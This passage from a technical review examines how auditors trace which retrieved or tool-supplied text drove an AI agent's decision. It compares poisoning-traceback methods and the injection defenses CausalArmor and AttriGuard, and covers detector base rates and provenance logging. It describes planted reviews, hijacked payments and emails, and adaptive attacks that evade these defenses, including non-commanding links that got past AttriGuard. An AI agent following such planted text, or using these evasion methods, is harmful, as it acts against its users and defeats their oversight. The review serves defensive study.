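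These scores are weaker evidence about influence than they seem. For each case, RAGCharacter records one piece of text found by matching the words of the wrong answer and another found by masking text and rerunning the model. The overlap scores use the first. The test cases also favor matching, because a case counts only if the model's answer agrees with a wrong answer in a retrieved passage. The results therefore show mainly that RAGCharacter can find a known wrong answer in a short list of passages.

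Matching the answer's words would be less useful in the supplier audit, because the name "supplier B" appears in both reviews and in the price list. Matching would mark the name in whichever document the retriever ranked highest. The text found by masking would be better evidence, but the shortcut relies on a single replay, so ordinary variation between runs could look like the effect of the mask. Cui and Liu acknowledge that their method may favor attacks with explicit wording and that responsibility might be spread over several separate phrases or passages.

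The number of usable cases also varied widely between models. GPT-5-mini declined to answer in 88% to 97% of runs and gave a traceable planted answer in 3% to 10%. Gemma 7B, an older open model from Google, gave one in 51% to 95%. Averaging results across models therefore gives the few successful attacks on a cautious model as much weight as the many on a model that is easy to mislead.

### Attackers who know the method

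An attacker who knows how a traceback method works can try to write text that evades it. Zhang and colleagues designed two such attacks against RAGForensics, one meant to mislead the judging model and the other to make planted text look harmless. In these tests, RAGForensics missed at most 4.7% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 4.3% of the harmless ones.

The RAGOrigin team modified all nine attacks in three ways, assuming that the attacker knew every detail of the system. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin still found all the planted texts, with a wrong-flag rate of at most 4%. In another test, where the planted texts worked only in combination, RAGOrigin missed at most 2% of them on any of the five collections.

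Another attack targeted the generation score directly. The score fell, but RAGOrigin still found every planted text because the two scores for matching the question stayed high. This helps an operator who wants to remove planted text, but for an auditor it means that RAGOrigin can trace an output to a text mainly because the text matches the question, with little evidence that it changed the output.

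Passing a test of this kind may prove little. RAGForensics withstood both of the informed attacks that its designers tried, but then missed most of the texts in the four refusal attacks. The RAGForensics paper had cited three of those four attacks but did not test them. Researchers who evaluate their own system can test only the evasions they think of, and a real attacker may think of others. Cui and Liu leave attacks adapted to RAGCharacter for future work.

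### What these tests leave out

In every test, the researchers know that the output is wrong, whereas the purchasing manager has only a recommendation that a colleague distrusts. All three methods take the output as given and look for text that produced or supports it. If B is the best supplier, they may return the best evidence for it, and an auditor who took the methods' label literally would call that evidence planted.

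The researchers also know that an attack took place, because every case in the main tests contains planted text. The wrong-flag rates come from the harmless texts in those cases. Suppose a method wrongly flags 2.7% of harmless texts and examines five texts in a case with no attack. If its errors are independent, it will flag at least one text in about 13% of such cases (1 − 0.973⁵). When attacks are rare, these false alarms make up a larger share of all flagged cases. The figure could be higher for RAGOrigin, because its clustering always labels some texts as planted.

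RAGOrigin and RAGForensics each have a proposed check for errors that no attack caused. RAGOrigin's check, described earlier, has the model answer without any retrieved text. For RAGForensics, Zhang and colleagues propose removing the flagged texts, asking the question again, and concluding that there was no attack if the same wrong answer returns. Both checks can mistake an error caused by an honest, out-of-date page for an attack. In the RAGForensics check, this is because the judging model would probably flag the page, and removing it would change the answer.

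Honest errors of that kind and honest disagreement are both rare in the test sets. For RAGOrigin's tests, a language model made up random answers that differed from the correct ones. Few honest texts would support a made-up answer, so a method can do well by treating any text that supports the wrong answer as planted. Documents about suppliers are different, because satisfied and dissatisfied customers can both be telling the truth. RAGOrigin also did well on a collection of open-ended questions, with accuracy that rounded to 100%, but there too an attacker had supplied the answers it was tracing.

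All the attacks are taken or adapted from published research, and most aim to produce one particular output. The RAGForensics and RAGOrigin papers exclude attacks that only try to make answers unreliable, without promoting a particular answer. A wrong answer caused by such an attack would give little information about which texts to suspect.

The scoring also treats every planted text as responsible, whether or not it affected the answer. If five planted passages all claim that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, one might be enough to produce that answer, and the other four may add almost nothing. A method that correctly flagged only that one would have a miss rate of 80%. If a method flagged a page that wasn't planted but did change the answer, the scoring would count that flag as wrong. To measure how well a method identifies influence, researchers would have to remove the texts in each case, alone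 and in combination, and compare the method's results with how the answer changed.

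## Tests of whether influence separates attacks from ordinary use

Before flagging a real decision, an auditor needs a pattern of influence that appears in attacks but seldom in ordinary use. Two recent defenses for agents both rely on the hypothesis that outside text drives the agent's action in a successful attack but only supplies facts in ordinary use, where the user's request drives the action.

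Suppose the purchasing manager's assistant had placed an order with supplier B instead of only making a recommendation. If the hypothesis is right, deleting the manager's request from the context should lower the probability of an ordinary order more than deleting any web page would. If a page had hijacked the assistant, deleting that page should lower the order's probability the most.

### CausalArmor: comparing the request with outside text

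*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a score. The method runs when an agent proposes a privileged action, meaning one with serious or irreversible effects, such as sending an email or moving money. It calculates a leave-one-out score, Δ, for the user's request and for each untrusted span, which in the paper's implementation is one tool result. Each score is the drop in the log-probability of the proposed action, Y, when that item is removed from the context.

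CausalArmor divides each score by the number of tokens in Y, written |Y|, and flags a span S when

Δ(S) / |Y| > Δ(U) / |Y| − τ

Here U is the user's request and τ sets how strict the test is. At the default, τ = 0, CausalArmor flags any span that supports the action more than the request does. Dividing by length doesn't change the result when τ = 0, because both sides have the same divisor. It lets the same nonzero τ work for short and long actions.

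For example, suppose a user asks an agent to summarize some web pages, and one page contains an instruction to email a file to a stranger. The agent's probability of sending that email is 0.50 with the full context, 0.40 without the user's request and 0.001 without the page. With natural logarithms, the request scores 0.22 and the page scores 6.2, so CausalArmor flags the page. Kim and colleagues don't treat a low score for the request as a warning by itself, because an agent that has lost track of its task could also produce one.

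When CausalArmor flags a span, a second language model rewrites it to remove instructions and keep relevant facts. CausalArmor also blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the span, and the agent then chooses its action again. The probabilities come from a smaller stand-in model, Gemma 3 12B. Kim and colleagues checked the stand-ins by measuring how many attacks the whole defense stopped. They did not check whether a stand-in's scores matched the original model's, which an auditor would also want to know.

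Tests of CausalArmor used three models and three styles of attack on AgentDojo, which simulates a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office. Attacks succeeded in 2% to 32% of cases without a defense and in at most 0.6% with CausalArmor. Harmless tasks took 22% to 30% longer with CausalArmor. The share of harmless tasks completed rose from 54% to 56% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fell from 89% to 82% with Claude 4 Sonnet and from 93% to 87% with Gemini 3 Pro. In a harder test, another language model read the conversation and tailored the planted text to it. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro then succeeded 89% of the time without a defense and 4% with CausalArmor.

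The paper also proves a limit on the chance that an attack succeeds after the cleaning step:

P(attack succeeds) ≤ T × M × exp(−(β + γ))

T is the number of steps and M is the number of malicious actions available. β measures how strongly the model favors the authorized action without the untrusted text, and γ measures how much more the cleaned text supports that action than a malicious one. With 10 steps, 5 malicious actions and β + γ = 8, the limit is 1.7%. The proof assumes that cleaning works, so an auditor can't use it to judge how often CausalArmor's flags are correct.

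CausalArmor also has leave-one-out's weakness with copies, so if two tool results contain the same instruction, both may score below the request. CausalArmor would avoid this problem if one search returned both reviews of supplier B, because it would treat them as a single span, but not if the assistant had fetched the pages separately. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread influence over several spans, and suggest scoring groups of spans together. They argue that such an attack would be hard to carry out in practice, because even the attacks in AgentDojo that unfolded over several steps depended on one decisive passage.

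### AttriGuard: weakening commands without removing facts

Deleting a bill from the context removes the amount due along with any instruction hidden in the bill. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, try to weaken only the instruction. Their test has five steps:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and AttriGuard holds it.
2. A language model rewrites the tool results received so far. It turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into reports, so that "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
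3. The agent's model chooses its next action again from the same request and the same earlier actions, but with the rewritten results.
4. AttriGuard compares the proposed call with the calls in this replay. The proposed call fails if the replay doesn't use the same tool, and passes if the replay makes an identical call. If only the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the proposed call fits the user's task.
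5. AttriGuard runs a call that passes. For a call that fails, it returns an empty result with a warning, and the agent continues.

The quantity that He and colleagues want to measure is the control effect of the outside text on a call c:

CE(c) = log P(c | original results) − log P(c | results without commanding force)

Commercial services often don't supply these probabilities, and no rewriting completely removes a text's force as a command. AttriGuard therefore replaces the calculation with the yes-or-no result of one replay. The replay keeps the agent's earlier actions as recorded, so small differences don't accumulate over several steps.

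On Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, four kinds of attack succeeded in up to 33% of AgentDojo cases without a defense, and in none with AttriGuard. With AttriGuard, the share of harmless tasks completed rose from 58% to 67% on Gemini but fell from 60% to 54% on Llama. Llama's loss was largest on travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls. He et al. attribute the loss to the model making different choices in the original run and the replay even when there was no attack. The strength of the rewriting also mattered. In a test on GPT-4.1-mini, 12% of attacks succeeded when AttriGuard only turned structured data into sentences and left commands as they were.

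The extra replay and rewriting roughly tripled the running time, from 11 to 32 seconds per task on Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds on Llama. Llama also used about twice as many tokens. Gemini's token use hardly rose, because the undefended agent had used tokens to carry out the attackers' instructions.

He and colleagues then ran an automated attacker that had information about how the defense worked, allowing it up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 4 cases on Gemini and 6 on Llama. The same attacker defeated MELON, another defense that compares an agent's behavior in two contexts, in 82% of the Gemini cases. All the successful attacks on AttriGuard made the agent open a particular website. The attacker could mention that the site had more information, without using commanding language. Opening the site was a plausible step in the user's task, so the agent still made the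 call in the replay and AttriGuard allowed it.

He and colleagues excluded tasks in which the user lets outside text decide the action. If a user asks an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, anyone who can edit the file can add an item, and the agent has not been hijacked when it carries that item out. They also excluded attacks that change only a written answer. These exclusions removed 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases. They kept cases of partial delegation, such as a request to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it isn't. If the page causes the agent to email Carol instead, it has more influence over the action than the user allowed.

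These exclusions are reasonable for a defense, but an auditor may have to investigate the excluded cases. The assistant originally recommended supplier B in a written answer, so neither AttriGuard nor CausalArmor would have tested that recommendation. And if the manager had told the assistant to order from whichever supplier had the best reviews, planted reviews could have determined which supplier it chose without containing any commands.

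### Using the tests after the action

Both methods are meant to stop an action before it happens, but an auditor can also apply them to a complete decision record. To compute CausalArmor's score, the auditor needs only the context, the recorded tool call and a model that provides probabilities. For AttriGuard's test, the auditor would rewrite the saved tool results and rerun the original model from the recorded step, enough times to report how often it still makes the call.

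The defenses' success rates are less useful to an auditor, because they don't measure how often a flag is wrong. When CausalArmor flags an honest document, the cleaning step may keep all the facts, and the agent may then propose the same action and complete the task. The mistake adds a little time but doesn't lower the completion rate. In an audit, the same mistake could lead someone to accuse a supplier of planting text.

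There is some evidence that such mistakes are common. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) could find no released code for CausalArmor, so they rebuilt its score from the published description. Their version triggered the cleaning step on 18 of 26 privileged decisions from harmless tasks. The sample is small, and the original system might behave differently from the reconstruction.

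A defense can also damage the record that an auditor needs later. CausalArmor replaces some of the agent's reasoning with a placeholder and some tool results with cleaned versions, so the operator would have to save the originals separately.

### The same payment with the account number in two places

Ordinary tests of a defense compare an attack with a harmless task, so the outside text, the action and its authorization can all change together. Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases to separate these changes, six each for payments, emails, calendar invitations and additions to a Slack workspace. In the first version of one payment case, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice and gives her account number. In the second, the agent gets the same number from a legitimate banking tool. The user's permission and the payment are identical, and only the source of the number differs. A third version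 changes the recipient to Mallory, whom the user never mentioned.

They scored each version with two models. The score is the support from the user's request minus the support from untrusted text, and a lower score means the version looks more like an attack.

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that moved toward an attack when the value came from a tool | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
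| Average change in score from moving the value | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Cases that switched from allowed to flagged at τ = 0 | 20 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Average score of the unauthorized action minus that of the authorized one | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cases in which moving the value changed the score more than removing authorization | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

The score responded to real violations, since the unauthorized action looked more like an attack on average with both models. But moving the account number changed the score about twice as much as a violation did, even though the payment stayed authorized.

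The score measured influence correctly in these cases. It attributes influence to whichever item contains the account number, whether that is the request or a tool result, because deleting that item removes the number. Ahad and colleagues traced 99.7% of the average change with Llama, and 96.4% with Gemma, to the value they had moved. The hypothesis fails here because a user can authorize an action without supplying every detail the agent needs to perform it.

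The same pattern appears in harmless benchmark tasks that were not designed to test for it. Across 29 privileged decisions in these tasks, the request had the most influence in 75% of cases where the user had stated the necessary value, but in only 17% of cases where the agent had to look it up. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 16 to 94 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Leong's false alarms, in which honest agents looked up a fact before sending a message, had a similar cause.

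Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. At τ = 0, the Llama scorer flagged 75% of the unauthorized actions and 62.5% of the authorized ones. If half the actions under review were unauthorized, a flag would raise the chance that an action was unauthorized from 50% to only about 55%. A threshold low enough to flag no authorized actions caught 25% of the unauthorized ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma. An extreme score might therefore be useful evidence, but Ahad and colleagues found these thresholds after seeing the results, so an auditor couldn't assume they would work on new cases.

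The researchers constructed the cases and wrote the unauthorized actions themselves, then had the models score them, which limits what can be concluded from both the successes and the failures. A harmless change can produce an attack-like score, but the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens when people use agents at work.

### Running AttriGuard on matched actions

AttriGuard's rewriting is meant to keep facts such as account numbers, so it might avoid this problem. Ahad and colleagues ran it 240 times on authorized actions and 240 times on unauthorized ones, with ten runs of each kind per case.

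| Result | Authorized actions | Unauthorized actions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed because the replay made an identical call | 70 | 138 |
| Sent to the judging model | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the judging model | 112 | 86 |
| Blocked in total | 113 (47.1%) | 87 (36.3%) |

AttriGuard blocked a smaller share of unauthorized actions than of authorized ones, by 10.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval from 36.3 points lower to 14.6 points higher). Because the interval includes zero, the test doesn't show that AttriGuard was worse than chance at telling the two apart, but it gives no evidence that AttriGuard blocked unauthorized actions more often.

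The judging model tended to separate unauthorized actions from authorized ones, blocking 85% of the unauthorized actions it received and 66% of the authorized ones. But more than half of the unauthorized actions never reached it, because the replay had produced the same call and AttriGuard let them through automatically. The experiment doesn't establish why the replay so often repeated the unauthorized call. An auditor who uses this method should check what the user permitted even when the replay produces the same call.

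This result is compatible with AttriGuard's success in stopping attacks, which He and colleagues measured over complete tasks. Ahad and colleagues ran agents through 14 complete tasks in which outside text contradicted the user. The unauthorized outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorized action, the agent then did what the user had asked in 12 of 13 cases. After it blocked an authorized action, the agent did not achieve the authorized result in any of the 9 cases. AttriGuard can therefore make an agent safer even if a block in the log is poor evidence that the blocked call was unauthorized.

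A call that got past a defense may not have been checked. In the version that Ahad and colleagues tested, AttriGuard could skip its check after a round in which every blocked call had returned an empty result. Of 168 privileged calls in the defended runs, 18 went unchecked, and 2 of those had the unauthorized effect. The fault may not exist in other versions, but an auditor should confirm that a defense examined the calls that passed it.

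The study also tested AgentWatcher, which finds influential text and has a language model judge it against written rules. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 4 of 24 authorized actions and 21 of 24 unauthorized ones. When the text contradicted the user, AgentWatcher flagged all 48 actions. In that case, the auditor would learn that the context contained a conflicting instruction, but not whether the agent had followed it.

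In another of the study's experiments, three models regenerated a single privileged action, and the researchers replayed the rest of the task as recorded. In 23 of 78 combinations of model and decision, the task usually still counted as a success even though the action or its effect had changed. The model had used the intended tool in 22 of those 23. An auditor who compared only tool names, or only whether the task succeeded, would have missed the changes.

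### Permission for each part of an action

In the payment to Alice, the banking tool may supply the account number, but it may not choose the recipient. An auditor therefore has to consider permission separately for each part of a tool call. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test on this principle in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*. It has 450 tasks in which an agent must choose its next action, each with eight pieces of evidence. The researchers labeled every piece three times, once for the choice of tool and once for each of two arguments.

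One label per piece of evidence isn't enough, because the same piece can bear on one part of a decision and not another. An old address in the agent's memory, for example, has no bearing on whether the agent should send an email, but it competes with the current address for the recipient argument. Liao and colleagues therefore label evidence separately for each target. They call it valid if its source is allowed to determine the target and it supports the correct value. They call it invalid, even if it is true and not malicious, if its source is not allowed to determine the target and it supports a different value.

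The main experiment added one statement to the context and changed only the line describing its source, from trusted and current to untrusted and external. Some statements supported the correct choice and others competed with it. Across five models with public weights, changing the source line changed the tool or argument in 5.4% of competing cases and 1.7% of supporting cases. The gap between these rates ranged from 0.2 percentage points for one small Qwen model to 8.7 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

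Most of the changes in the competing cases were improvements. Labeling a competing statement as untrusted corrected 4.0% of choices and made 1.2% go from correct to incorrect. An auditor who measured only how often the action changed would have counted both as sensitivity to the source, unable to tell the corrections from the new errors.

A competing statement still influenced the models when it was labeled untrusted. They made errors on 6.7% of targets before the researchers added the statement and on 9.5% afterward, even though the prompt contained an explicit policy on which sources to trust. Without the policy, the rate was 14.9%. The policy's effect depended heavily on the model. It lowered Mistral's error rate from 20.8% to 2.7% but made no clear difference to DeepSeek's.

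Influence that an auditor can't see in the full context may appear when better evidence is missing. In one task, the user had authorized two bags for a flight, but an old preference in the context was for four. Qwen3-4B chose two. When Liao and colleagues removed the current authorization, it chose four, and when they also removed the old preference, it chose two again. They found this sequence of right, wrong and right choices in 2.4% of comparisons. A correct action can therefore hide a dependence on unauthorized text, which might cause an error the next time a lookup fails.

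The researchers also tried to detect missing authorization from the interactions between pieces of evidence, using the same kind of calculation as Shapley values. Combinations that included invalid evidence accounted for slightly more of the interaction than chance would predict. But the difference reversed when the researchers compared invalid evidence with other evidence that also favored a competing answer. The calculation may therefore have detected evidence that favored another answer rather than evidence whose source lacked permission.

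The source line was only text in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how models treat evidence that really arrives through different channels. Liao and colleagues also deliberately filled the tasks with competing evidence, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents make these errors in practice.

### Comparing influence with permission

Together, the results support using influence to find the text behind an action, but not treating the amount of influence as a measure of wrongdoing. To judge whether an influence was proper, the auditor needs to know separately what the user and the company's policies allowed.

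Suppose the purchasing manager had told the assistant to order 200 chairs from the cheapest supplier on the company's price list. Company policy says that payment details must come from an approved vendor file. After testing each part of the order separately, the auditor might find this:

| Part of the order | Source allowed to determine it | Item with the most influence | Within permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
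| Decision to place an order | Manager's request | Manager's request | Yes |
| Quantity | Manager's request | Manager's request | Yes |
| Supplier | Price list | Price list | Yes |
| Payment account | Approved vendor file | Supplier B's web page | No |

A single score for the whole call would combine the price list's proper influence with the web page's improper influence. It could also flag the order even if the payment account had come from the vendor file, because the request contains neither the supplier's name nor the account number.

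The comparison can also miss an attack. If someone had altered supplier B's price in the price list, the list would still be the permitted source and still determine the choice, so the auditor would also have to check the list's contents and history.

Writing down the permissions takes judgment. In the study by Liao and colleagues, three outside annotators with PhD-level training relabeled part of the evidence using the original team's written guide. Their exact agreement was only 67%, and their consensus matched the team's labels 79% of the time, even though the tasks had clear goals and a single correct action. The manager asked which supplier to use without specifying what evidence the assistant could rely on. If no policy covers this, the auditor can report that the reviews changed the recommendation, but has to ask the manager whether she would have allowed them to.

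## From a suspicious pattern to a finding of attack

An auditor may find that the two reviews tipped the recommendation toward supplier B, and the purchasing manager may say that she would not have allowed them to do so. Neither fact shows that someone planted the reviews. A flag raises the probability that an attack occurred, but that probability also depends on how often harmless cases raise the same flag and how common attacks are.

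### The chance that a flagged case is an attack

Let π be the prevalence, or the share of attacks among the cases under audit. Let r be the detection rate, the share of attacks that the audit flags, and f the false-positive rate. Flagged attacks then make up πr of all cases, and flagged harmless cases make up (1 − π)f, so

P(attack | flag) = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

Suppose an operator audits 10,000 sessions, 1% of which are attacks, using Leong's rule, which flags any session where the agent looks up a memory before sending a message. With a detection rate of 98% and the lower of the rule's two false-positive rates, 24.7%, it flags 98 of the 100 attacks and about 2,445 of the 9,900 harmless sessions. Only about 3.85% of the flags are correct, which matches the maximum Leong reports for this prevalence. With the higher false-positive rate, 57.6%, the share falls to 1.7%.

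The same formula is easier to reuse with odds, meaning the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (r / f)

For this rule, r / f is 0.98 / 0.247, or about 4. A flag therefore roughly quadruples the odds of an attack, from 1:99 to about 4:99.

Researchers usually test detectors on collections where attacks are common, which makes the flags look more reliable than they would be in routine use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of programs that search agents' tool calls for signs of an attack. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives an example with failed agent runs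 instead of attacks. On a test set where 87% of runs had failed, 97% to 99% of the detector's flags were correct. At a detection rate of 63% and a false-positive rate of 10%, 25% of flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did.

Abbasi and colleagues also tested detectors on the records of finished sessions, as an auditor would. One used the number of calls to each tool and features such as session length. It ranked a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless session 88% of the time. But if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one.

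The mix of harmless sessions also affected the share of flags that were correct. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a prevalence of 2%, 11.7% of its flags would be correct if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. Results also varied between benchmarks. For AlignmentCheck, a published monitor run here on Claude Sonnet 5.5, 32% of flags would be correct on AgentDojo sessions but only 5% on sessions from AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent runs. An auditor therefore can't assume that r and f from a published test hold for another system.

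A missing flag can be just as misleading. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted tool results, the tool-count detector's detection rate fell from 77% to 3%. They didn't check whether the longer attacks would still work on an agent.

### Starting from a reported incident

The auditor examined the supplier recommendation because a colleague objected to it, and attacks are probably more common among decisions that people complain about than among all decisions. The table shows how much the starting share of attacks matters, using a detection rate of 98% throughout. It includes a false-positive rate of 1%, the level at which *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares detectors, because a system that screens every tool result handles far more harmless results than injected ones.

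| Attacks among the cases examined | Chance that a flag is correct if f = 57.6% | If f = 24.7% | If f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 50% |
| 5% | 8% | 17% | 84% |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 96% |
| 50% | 63% | 80% | 99% |

With a false-positive rate of 24.7%, a flagged case in routine traffic has a 3.9% chance of being an attack. Among reported incidents, the chance rises to 50% if a fifth of them are attacks. The one-fifth share is illustrative, and an auditor would have to estimate the real share from earlier investigations. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends giving results for a plausible range of shares because organizations rarely know the exact share. It also notes that an organization can raise the share of attacks among the cases it checks by checking only high-value decisions.

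The table uses the same f for reported incidents as for routine traffic, which may be wrong. People report decisions that look bad, so the reported incidents that were not attacks will include many where an outdated or mistaken document had a strong influence. If a method flags 80% of these non-attack incidents, r / f falls to about 1.2, and a flag raises a 20% chance of an attack to only 23%. The auditor should therefore measure the false-positive rate on reported incidents that turned out not to be attacks.

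### Six explanations for a dominant item

Suppose that removing one item changes the output far more than removing any other. At least six explanations could account for this:

| Explanation | What the auditor would expect to find |
|---|---|
| It was the best evidence | Independent sources confirm what it claims |
| It was out of date | Its claims were true when the author wrote it |
| It was mistaken | The author had nothing to gain, and may have corrected the error later |
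| It was duplicated | The copies go back to one original, and other sites had ordinary reasons to repeat it |
| It was promotional | An interested party wrote it to persuade human readers |
| Someone planted it | Someone wrote, altered or placed it so that an assistant would use it |

These explanations can overlap. For example, if B's agency copied an honest but outdated review onto a second site to influence assistants, the review would be outdated, duplicated and planted.

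An influence score does little to distinguish planted reviews from honest reviews that decide a recommendation. If large scores are equally common for both, a large score doesn't change the odds that a review was planted rather than honest. The auditor needs evidence that is much more likely if someone planted the item than if nobody did.

### Evidence from outside the decision

Knowing who wrote a suspicious text, and who changed it later, helps most in deciding whether it is part of an attack. Operators can prepare to trace this when they add documents to a knowledge base. In *RAGtrap*, Kapelinski and Kreutz describe a system that saves a signed record of each passage as it arrives. The record contains the passage's web address, the party that supplied it, the time, and a hash of the exact text. To trace a suspect passage, an investigator computes its hash and looks up the matching record,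 without calling a language model. The signature shows whether anyone has altered the record since.

The lookup returns no source if the investigator's copy differs from the original by a single character. Kapelinski and Kreutz therefore advise reading the passage back from the knowledge base, since an answer log may contain a reworded version. The lookup also returns no source if two parties supplied identical text, as could happen with a review that appears word for word on two sites. Even a successful lookup might name only the trade site that published the review, and the auditor would still have to ask the site who posted it. Kapelinski and Kreutz write that the signature certifies where a passage came from, "not that it is safe".

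A familiar web address can also mislead, because a long-established site may have a new owner with different aims. Kapelinski and Kreutz cite a study by Carlini and others of two public image collections made up of web addresses. Some of the addresses belonged to expired domains, and an attacker could have spent $60 to register enough of these domains to control 0.01% of each collection.

The timing of a text can support or weaken a suspicion. The study by Carlini and others also describes an attacker who edits a Wikipedia page shortly before a scheduled copy is made. If someone added praise for B to a page an hour before the assistant's index collected it, then removed the praise the next day, that would be hard to explain as ordinary editing. A review posted years before the company had an assistant was probably not written to influence one. Most cases will be less clear, since an honest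 customer may also post a review just before the manager asks her question.

An operator with many decision records can search them for repeated text. In the AgentDojo sessions that Abbasi and colleagues studied, five fixed strings appeared in 99.6% of the sessions that attackers had hijacked and in none of the harmless ones. The strings also appeared in 94.7% of the sessions where the attack had failed, so they were good evidence that text had been planted but poor evidence that it had worked. The benchmark reuses its wording, but a real attacker could reword each copy. Honest text also repeats, in press releases and product descriptions, so a repeated instruction to assistants is more suspicious than a repeated claim about delivery times.

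Planted text may also fit one request unusually well, but so can an honest FAQ page. A better sign is text that supplies exactly what an assistant lacks for one action. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) used a language model to write emails meant to make an email assistant send messages its user had not authorized. When a broad claim of permission failed, the attacking model narrowed it until it fit the requested action. When the assistant held back because a detail was missing, the attacking model added that detail to a forged quotation from the user. An auditor who finds such an email should ask the person quoted whether the quotation is real.

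Knowing who benefits gives the auditor someone to investigate, but on its own it is weak evidence of an attack. B gains from every favorable review, including honest ones. A competitor could even plant crude praise of B in the hope that an audit would discredit B's genuine reviews.

An auditor can use the odds formula to combine such evidence. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that B's agency planted the reviews, and that the only alternative is a satisfied customer who posted the same review twice. Both reviews appeared on the same day, which is about equally likely in either case, so the odds don't change. The trade sites then confirm that B's agency created both accounts. If this would be true in half of the planted cases and one in 200 of the honest ones, the confirmation multiplies the odds by 100. They become 100 to 9, or about a 92% chance that the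 agency planted the reviews.

These numbers are invented, and an auditor could seldom measure the real ones, but the example shows why one account record can matter more than several further influence tests. The auditor should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a review has a high leave-one-out score, a high Shapley value adds little evidence, because both scores come from the same model's response to the same text.

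### Tracing text to the function that admitted it

If nobody recorded where a passage came from, the application's source code may help trace it. In *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, Cai, Kim and Liu (2026) present Origin, a tool that helps an analyst find the compromise entry point, the function call that first brought malicious content into the application. The analyst identifies this call by function name, file and line number.

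The main example involves GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that searches for information and writes reports. A user complains that one report contains false information. The analyst considers three causes: the model invented the information, someone manipulated a web page, or someone poisoned the knowledge base. The analyst can rule out the first two from the log, but the log doesn't record which function loaded the poisoned document. The source code contains 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside content. Using clues in the log, the analyst can narrow these to 1,518, which would still take hours to check by hand.

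Origin narrows the search in four steps:

1. It follows the data returned by each of these calls through the program and builds a graph of every variable the data can reach.
2. It groups the program's functions by what they do, such as receiving input, acting through tools, reading stored information or assembling the prompt. Developers label a few functions, and Origin uses rules to classify the rest.
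3. The analyst asks a broad question, for example whether stored information can reach the prompt and whether the prompt can then affect a tool action. Origin returns the matching part of the graph.
4. The analyst selects a likely starting point and end point in that part, and Origin lists the possible paths between them.

Cai and colleagues tested Origin on eight attack incidents in five applications. The analyst found the correct entry point every time, using two queries in five incidents and four in the other three. The broad questions left 6% to 36% of the graph to inspect. Developers had to label 2% to 9% of the functions.

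All eight incidents were attacks with an entry point the researchers could check, so the results don't show how Origin would handle an honest error. It would presumably trace an outdated document to the same function call as a poisoned one. Cai and colleagues also exclude agents such as OpenClaw, in which the model decides at each step what to do next, because the source code alone can't show which tool brought in the text. Origin did work on SWE-agent, whose model chooses tools in a loop, but the malicious text entered before the loop began and the harm occurred after it ended. If the purchasing manager's assistant decides for itself which searches to run, Origin may not be able to trace the reviews.

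An auditor can find the correct entry point and still not know who wrote the text that entered there. In the GPT-Researcher incident, the entry point was the line of code that loads documents from the knowledge base, and the same line also loaded the honest documents. An attacker may also change a document before the application reads it, in which case the application has no record of the change. This happened in the incident involving MetaGPT, a program in which several agents write software together. An attacker altered a specification file after one agent saved it and before another read it. The entry point was the function that read the file, so an auditor would need the file's access records to find out who changed it.

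An auditor also cannot infer intent from the entry point alone. In one incident involving Quivr, an assistant that stores past conversations, the malicious text entered through the function that receives chat messages. If the application logged the sender, the auditor could find the account. But the account holder may have clicked a link that filled in the message, as with the summary buttons that Microsoft found, without knowing what the message contained.

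### When an honest case and an attack look identical

Sometimes the available evidence would be exactly the same whether or not there had been an attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that an agent in this position can't avoid both kinds of error. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. In one case the approval is real and the agent should pay. In the other, an attacker invented it. The agent has the same email, history and verification results in both cases, so it must pay with the same probability, p. Therefore

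chance of paying the attacker + chance of refusing the honest request = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two errors, paying the attacker or refusing the honest request, must have a probability of 50% or more. An agent can avoid one error entirely by always paying or always refusing, but it will then always make the other.

The theorem doesn't prove that such a pair of cases exists in every deployment. That depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker can control. The study's experiments suggest that the two cases can be hard to tell apart in practice. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prepared 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply or used neutral wording. Given only the email, two programs that detect prompt injection scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where guessing scores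 0.5.

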